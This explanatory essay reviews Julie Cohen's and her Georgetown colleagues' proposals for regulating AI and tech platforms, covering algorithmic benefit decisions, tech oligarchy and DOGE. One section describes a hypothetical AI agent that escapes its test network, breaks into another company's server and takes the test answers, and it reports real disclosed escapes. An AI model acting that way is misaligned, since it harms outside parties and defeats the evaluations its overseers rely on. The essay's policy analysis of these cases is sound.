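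The proposal therefore keeps some of the familiar problems of risk regulation. An agency that picks the wrong indicators will miss the threat, and testers will not think of every failure. The authors acknowledge that success may look like nothing happening. It would then be hard to tell whether the regime had prevented a disaster or whether none was coming.

### When the government uses the machine

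Many lawyers worry about deference to agencies because they regard judges as the main protection against arbitrary government. Cohen and colleagues think the classic picture of the rule of law no longer fits. In that picture, an official applies a settled general rule to a particular case and gives reasons that a court can check. A machine-learning system that decides benefit claims instead makes predictions from data about a whole population. Its results shift as the data change, and often nobody can explain why it refused a particular person's claim.

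Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process a claimant is due by weighing her interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. The authors argue that many safeguards now lie in how engineers design and train the system, long before any claimant appears. They do not propose a right to challenge each of those stages because they fear that the extra hearings would paralyse the programmes people depend on.

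They would instead have agencies pool most appeals and look for patterns. Human experts would also decide a sample of cases without seeing the computer's recommendation, because reviewers who see it may defer to it. If the experts found that the system gave too little weight to some kind of evidence, the agency would reopen every affected case and automatically reverse the wrongful denials. Claimants could talk to a trained guide, who could flag a troubling case but not change the decision.

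This would help people who never appeal, for whom court-based review does little. It would do less for a claimant whose case is too unusual to fit a pattern. The authors accept that the Constitution requires some role for appeals but do not work out how an agency would identify the cases that need individual attention.

### An AI agent that leaves its test

A hypothetical case shows how the tools might work together. A company tests the hacking skills of an unreleased AI agent inside a closed network. Engineers leave one connection open so the agent can download software. The agent uses the connection to break into another company's server, where it finds the answers to the test.

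The open connection would be a natural place for a governance seam. The regulator could require a gateway there that records all traffic and blocks anything above a set limit. After the escape, investigators would ask for the company's "diff map", a record of how its policies become code. Cohen and colleagues would require all but the smallest companies to keep one. The map might show that the written policy forbade internet access and that a manager had approved an exception.

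The regulator would have to trace everyone responsible before bringing or settling charges, and it could order the company to rebuild its test environment. Executives in industries that Congress or a regulator designated as risky would be liable even if they knew nothing of the exception. A manager who had formally objected in time could use the objection as a defence.

However, the duty to notify regulators might not have helped, because it covers systems that a company intends to launch, use in a new way or change significantly. An agent kept for internal research might not fit any of these categories. The precautionary regime could cover such an agent if Congress told an agency to track escapes, because that regime does not depend on a product launch.

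The European Union's risk-based AI Act has a similar gap, because it excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. It does give providers of the most powerful general-purpose models extra duties, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. As The Next Web reported in August 2026, the European Commission can now evaluate these models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

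Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the research exclusion puts such tests beyond the Act's reach. The Commission may be able to respond that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although an accidental escape is hard to describe as a planned test. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

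### Cost, capture and the President

New agencies, licences and records would cost a great deal, and the authors give no total. In the legitimacy paper, they set aside operating costs and conflicts with existing law, writing that "it is current law that needs to change". They concede that diff maps will often be expensive and that full reproducibility can take a lot of storage and computing power.

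Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* does not respond to Cohen, but its figures show why smaller companies might worry about the cost of compliance. He reports that complying with Europe's data protection law cost Fortune 500 companies about $16 million and medium-sized businesses about $3 million, a far larger share of their budgets. He would have AI laws expire unless legislators renew them, and would delay new duties until the regulator shows that it can enforce them. Cohen and colleagues want agencies to update rules regularly but oppose automatic expiry, which they think would worsen the paralysis. Delaying a law until the regulator is ready fits better with their demand for money and staff, though opponents could then block the law by refusing to fund the regulator.

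The authors use history to answer the charge that regulation stifles innovation. Government investment helped create the internet and air travel, and safety rules encouraged research on better protection for people in cars. These examples show that regulation can steer innovation, but not that early testing of every significant change to an AI system would be cheap, since companies change software far more often than aircraft designs.

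To guard against capture by industry, Cohen and colleagues want several federal agencies and the states to enforce the same laws, so that a company cannot escape by winning over one regulator. Agencies would also have to publish their reasons for dropping certain cases, and senior officials would be barred for two years from working for companies they had regulated. The evidence on personal liability is less encouraging. After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain began requiring financial firms to name the managers responsible for particular functions, but Cohen and colleagues report that scholars have found few actions against individuals, low penalties and long delays.

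A government that can license language models could also use that power against its critics. The authors would bar the use of monitoring data in unrelated police and immigration investigations. They also propose an Office of Government Integrity to watch how officials use government systems, and cite the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to show why it is needed. The office could warn of abuse but not stop it. Its staff could inspect government systems but not alter them or open citizens' personal data, and permanent logs would record everything they did.

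The authors want this office to be independent, but the Supreme Court made that harder less than two months after they published the plan. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the President. Congress cannot restore that protection with an ordinary statute. The authors had considered placing oversight in Congress but thought it might be too weak a check. That option now looks stronger. Their proposal to let state attorneys general enforce new federal laws also matters more now, because those officials do not answer to the President.

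### Caputo's alternative

Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, agrees with much of this diagnosis. He argues that government needs experts to manage complicated technology, but that courts and voters struggle to understand what those experts do. Lawmakers and judges responded by adding procedures, which over time made agencies slower and harder to follow. Cohen and her co-authors would replace much of the resulting law, while Caputo would adapt it and use AI to make the government's work easier to check.

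Suppose a benefits agency updates the model that assesses disability claims. Under Caputo's plan, a "Model and System Dossier" would record the model's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If the update effectively changed the rule for who qualifies, the agency would have to go through a new public process. A court would defer to the agency if the agency had audited the model against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. Because one audit can cover thousands of decisions, Caputo expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the work being overseen.

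His plan keeps judges in a role they already know, which may make it easier to adopt. Like the Georgetown authors, he prefers checking whole systems over single decisions. But their criticism of auditors also applies to his plan, because an agency that earns deference through an audit has a reason to want a lenient one. Assigning auditors at random would help.

Caputo's three devices cover the AI that agencies use, so they would not apply to the company whose agent escaped. If an agency used AI to test that agent, it would need the Georgetown powers to get access to the agent, and a record like Caputo's to show a court that its testing model worked.

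## What does she say about the owners of the platforms and their plans for AI?

The Georgetown papers mostly treat an AI company as an organisation, with engineers, policies and records that an agency can inspect. Cohen has also written about the people who own these companies and what they want. That work grew out of her study of social media, where a few platforms shape what billions of people see and say.

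### Public debate as infrastructure

Free-speech lawyers use the term "public sphere" for the shared space where people exchange arguments. In *Infrastructuring the Digital Public Sphere* (2023), Cohen argues that American scholars mostly ask who owns this space and who removes what from it, and pay too little attention to how it is built. She wants them to think of it as infrastructure, which shapes what people do even though they take it for granted until it breaks. For example, a toll road that stops every car produces different traffic from one that charges cars without stopping them.

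Suppose a group wants to keep young people from voting and pays to spread a false claim that polling stations close at noon. The platform's advertising dashboard lets the group describe or upload its target audience and submit several versions of the claim. Meta's dashboard then tests which version draws the most reactions from which users. Platforms also give app developers software kits that report users' behaviour back to the platform, and this supplies some of the data for the matching. As people react, the feed shows the claim to more people.

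Cohen doubts the value of election rules that police single messages, because deleting one post leaves in place the systems that can spread the next. In *Tailoring Election Regulation* (2020), she focuses instead on how platforms target and spread political material.

Cohen uses the term "limbic media", after the brain's limbic system, for systems that act on people's impulses and emotions. In *Internet Utopianism and the Practical Inevitability of Law*, she describes feedback loops between stimulus and response that reward outrage and deepen existing divisions. Elsewhere she cites a 2017 *Guardian* report that Facebook had told advertisers it could identify teenagers who felt "insecure" or "worthless". She accepts that platforms did not create the divisions they amplify, and that people are easily distracted and prone to follow others. The fact that outrage spreads well does not show that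 it changes votes.

Cohen distrusts the attractive words companies use for all this. Her phrase "surveillance-innovation complex" describes an alliance of interests that presents data collection as innovation, which makes anyone who wants to limit it seem to oppose progress. She thinks the word "moderation" also helps platforms, because it makes them sound restrained and draws attention away from why the flow of information is immoderate in the first place. She has the same doubt about the "trust and safety" departments that do much of the moderating. In *Scaling Trust and Other Fictions*, she argues that people can trust a doctor or a priest in the full sense because the two can know each other as human beings. An automated system dealing with millions of people at once cannot create that relationship by accepting a legal duty of care.

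### What makes an owner an oligarch?

In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), Cohen turns from these systems to the few very rich men who control them. Following the political scientist Jeffrey Winters, she defines an oligarch as someone who commands an enormous fortune and uses it politically, to defend or enlarge that fortune and the social position it brings. A capitalist, by contrast, uses money to do business, which may then have political effects. A general or party leader can belong to a country's elite without being an oligarch.

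Winters distinguishes four main types of oligarchy. Warlords use force themselves, and ruling oligarchs govern together through institutions. In a sultanistic oligarchy, one man rules and protects the wealth of the others, as Suharto did in Indonesia. Civil oligarchs give up force and let the law protect their property, so they direct their political efforts mainly at avoiding tax. In 2011 Winters placed American oligarchs close to the civil type.

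Cohen thinks technology owners have outgrown civil oligarchy. They file company reports and pay taxes "after a fashion", as civil oligarchs do, but they run their companies like personal sultanates. Occasionally they co-operate like ruling oligarchs, for instance to remove some especially troubling kinds of content. She describes tech oligarchy as a mixture of these forms, in which a few owners use their wealth and control of infrastructure to secure lasting personal advantage.

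Company law makes much of this possible. A founder who sells shares to the public normally gets money to grow the company and in return has to answer to the new shareholders. A dual-class share structure removes that obligation. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, of which the founder holds 12 million with ten votes each and the public holds 88 million with one vote each. The founder owns 12 per cent of the company but casts 120 million of the 208 million votes, or about 58 per cent, so unhappy shareholders can sell their shares but cannot vote the founder out.

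Lawyers developed the device for closely held businesses such as publishers, then used it in the 1980s to fend off hostile takeovers. Technology founders began using it around 2000, and Cohen says it has kept Google, Facebook and Palantir, the data analytics company, in their founders' hands. Founder control matters more at these companies than it would at a shoe company, because governments, newspapers and even rival firms depend on their storage, software and networks, and one man's decision can change the terms for all of them.

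### Why ordinary regulation barely touches them

Regulators usually fine a company and expect its shareholders or directors to make the managers behave. A founder with most of the votes has little to fear from shareholders or directors. American law also rarely holds executives liable for their companies' civil violations, and prosecutors have seldom used a doctrine that lets them charge senior officers over systemic wrongdoing. Cohen points to the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 order against Facebook, which did try to constrain Mark Zuckerberg personally. It required him to certify compliance every quarter and required the company to set up an independent privacy committee. In 2023 the Commission alleged that the company had repeatedly violated the order.

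Industrialists have often fought regulation and then accepted it, because they wanted a stable country to do business in. Cohen thinks technology owners are more volatile, partly because they see themselves as misunderstood idealists. She traces this to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future. Someone who expects technology to rescue those people may regard a privacy law or an antitrust case as a threat to humanity.

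Cohen's account groups together people who disagree sharply. The investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, which she treats as a central text, lists "existential risk" among the names of a campaign against technology. Many effective altruists, however, consider AI an existential risk and want governments to regulate it. Cohen mentions that view only in a short parenthesis. Her argument about voting shares and fines does not depend on these people sharing an ideology, and it is stronger without that claim.

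### Money and government

Cohen argues that technology owners are trying to change the institutions that make the rules, from outside through finance and from inside through public administration. She says this goes further than ordinary regulatory capture, in which a bank, for example, persuades its regulator to loosen a rule, but the regulator goes on making rules.

The outside route began with Bitcoin, whose users keep a shared public record of payments without a central bank. Its admirers hoped such currencies would free people from state control of money. But most people don't want to manage cryptographic keys, so they use companies that store their coins, run exchanges and arrange loans. Cohen points out that these services, which make up much of what the industry calls decentralised finance, recreate central points of control, and that investors such as Andreessen and Peter Thiel have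 put money into this market. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped start Worldcoin, which identifies each user by an eye scan.

These investors still depend on the dollar, because a coin is worth little to them unless they can measure its value in ordinary money and eventually cash it in. Cohen expected Congress to let companies outside banking, including the largest platforms, issue coins tied to the dollar. Congress passed such a law in July 2025, though large listed companies outside finance need special approval. The state guarantees the currency the business relies on, while more payments pass through private systems that the state struggles to supervise.

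The inside route was DOGE, the efficiency department that Elon Musk led in the first months of President Trump's second term. Its staff dismissed officials, ended programmes and gained deep access to the computer systems that authorise federal payments and hold personal records. Cohen thinks DOGE's main purpose was to rebuild the government in a form that oligarchs could direct, though she also accepts other observers' explanations that it was an extreme round of budget cuts or a way for Musk to win contracts. She connects DOGE with the writer Curtis Yarvin, whom Thiel has backed. Yarvin proposed dismissing all government employees and appointing a "CEO" to run the executive branch without interference from Congress or the courts.

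Her evidence for this purpose is suggestive but not conclusive. Andreessen and Thiel helped to recruit DOGE's staff, and she says Thiel's company Palantir is working to combine the government's personal data in one database. But recruiting from the same network does not prove that the owners share a plan, and they compete fiercely. Musk and Altman have fought over OpenAI for years, and Musk and Jeff Bezos compete for space contracts. Musk also fell out with Trump in June 2025. That November, Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director and a former partner at Andreessen's investment firm, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body. Cohen had already left open whether one man or a quarrelsome group would end up dominant.

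None of the platform owners would gain from the state's collapse. Palantir and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, sell to the government, and the owners all need courts to enforce their contracts and property rights. In Cohen's words, the state is "both hateful and necessary". She therefore expects them to preserve its budget and its demand for security while weakening its power to supervise them.

### Artificial general intelligence and settlements in space

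Part IV of the article deals with plans that many lawyers dismiss as science fiction. Musk wants to settle Mars, and Bezos wants people to live in huge free-floating space stations. Cohen is interested in what these attempts are already doing, and says that whether either will succeed is not her "principal concern". When private companies build the rockets, public laboratories lose the ability to build them, and officials have to oversee launches using whatever data the companies supply. A single accident could fill the nearest orbits with debris and disable satellites that everyone depends on. The settlements would rely for a long time on mines, factories and workers on Earth.

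Cohen also sets aside whether the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches and eventually surpasses human intelligence, will succeed. She describes the race as "a bid to displace messy humans and their inconvenient moral and ethical commitments". A benefits official can refuse an unlawful instruction, and a scientist can publish an unwelcome result. If an AI system takes over their work, whoever controls the system no longer has to persuade them. Cohen expects the owners of these systems to gain power over government and research in this way, and everyone else to find it harder even to imagine a different course.

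Her most concrete example is research in biology, chemistry and computer science, which increasingly needs computing power that only a few companies can easily supply. To get it, talented researchers leave universities for companies, where they work under trade-secret agreements and need approval to publish. Two Google scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a computer model of how proteins fold.

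Cohen is sarcastic about the promise that AGI will cure diseases and solve climate change, so a reader could take her for a sceptic about the technology. Progress since 2025 has made such scepticism much harder to defend. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems have since solved problems that research mathematicians had left open. AI companies also use their own models for much of their coding and some of their research.

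Her claim about control could be true even if the technology succeeds, and these results make it more important. If AI does a growing share of research, the people who direct the AI have more say over what gets studied and who learns the answers. But AI progress has been less concentrated than she feared. She warns of a future that technology oligarchs "alone determine", whereas Chinese companies now give away models that are only months behind the best American ones.

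### Who controls the leading AI companies?

Cohen's account of share structures fits some AI developers much better than others. The founders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares that carry ten votes each, which together have given them just over half the votes. Sundar Pichai complicates the fit, because Cohen counts him among the "top-tier oligarchs" although he is a hired chief executive. The account fits Musk's xAI better, because xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026 and Cohen reports that SpaceX's two-tier shares let Musk keep effective control.

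Cohen acknowledges that OpenAI does not fit her account easily. When she wrote, an independent board controlled it and nobody knew where its restructuring would lead. Under the arrangement it announced in October 2025, a non-profit foundation kept about 26 per cent of the business and the power to appoint its directors. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and Altman received no shares. But formal control can be a misleading guide to who has power. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. His power came from the loyalty of employees and investors, whereas Winters's definition requires a fortune put to political use.

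Anthropic also doesn't fit well with Cohen's point about founders' voting control. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, has the power to elect most of its directors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make the strongest public models, and the point about voting control applies only to Google. The other half of Cohen's account, control of infrastructure that other people need, applies to all three.

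### Praise and objections

Two law professors have reviewed the article favorably in Jotwell, a journal for reviews of work that the reviewers like. One of them, Ignacio Cofone, applied it to AI policy in his January 2026 review. He thinks that model evaluations, watermarks and fixed risk tiers, which are popular with regulators, cannot replace a decision about whether essential information systems should be in private hands.

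Jodi Short, who reviewed a draft in Jotwell in June 2025, notes that earlier campaigns for deregulation tended to produce more rules, because businesses often want regulation to keep markets stable and hold back competitors. She credits Cohen with beginning to explain why DOGE was different, and asks whether owners who ignore other laws will ignore administrative law too. Short co-signed some of the Georgetown proposals, so she is closer to an ally than an independent reviewer.

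A libertarian would reply that Cohen worries about the wrong danger, because a government can imprison people and a platform can only close their accounts. Her title plays on *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which the philosopher Robert Nozick defended a "night watchman" state that does little more than protect people from force and fraud. Many defenders of an open internet also fear that regulating platforms will lead to censorship. DOGE supports the libertarian argument too, since Musk's staff could reach so many personal records because the government had collected them, and a smaller state would have held fewer.

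Cohen answers that large private powers can grow out of the voluntary co-operation Nozick wanted to protect, and can then take over the state. Her reply counts against the hope that deregulation will disperse power, because the owners she describes want to keep the contracts and the security agencies. It answers the point about records less well, and any plan to give agencies more data has to address that point.

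Another objection is that personalities matter less than business models and competition. A hired manager whose company depended on advertising would probably build much the same feed as Zuckerberg, and an AI company that slowed down alone might lose its customers. Cohen's own 2023 essay supports this view, since it criticises lawyers for focusing on ownership at the expense of design. Personal control explains more when an owner does something that makes little commercial sense, and Cohen thinks the dominant platforms do this unusually often.

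She doubts that competition law will solve the problem. *Scaling Trust* argues that attacking bigness barely addresses the harms of automated personalisation. Her 2025 article goes further and suggests reconsidering the popular effort to break up Google, because a breakup might help the rival owners whom Andreessen and Thiel favour. But her account of voting shares points to a fairly ordinary remedy, which is for legislators or stock exchanges to make founders' extra votes expire after a set number of years. That would not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would weaken her claim that tools designed to address corporate power cannot deal with tech oligarchy.

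### Stronger agencies in whose hands?

Cohen ends the article by saying that neither ordinary regulation nor traditional public law is likely to be enough, and that other measures "will need to be invented" or perhaps rediscovered in history. She expects strong resistance and no decisive popular support. Over the same years, however, she and her Georgetown colleagues have been designing agencies that could license language models, obtain companies' code and place permanent supervisors inside the largest platforms.

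Some of those designs do address the problems she identifies. Personal liability would apply even to an executive whom shareholders cannot remove, and inspectors with direct access would not have to rely on the data a company chose to provide. But if technology owners can take over an agency, giving it new powers gives them a reason to do so. An owner with friends in the licensing office could delay a rival's model, and one with access to the agency's files could read the rival's code. The proposed Office of Government Integrity would have no power to stop either of them. The government would have to protect the agencies from the owners before Congress gave the agencies these powers, but according to Cohen, the owners already have great influence over the government.
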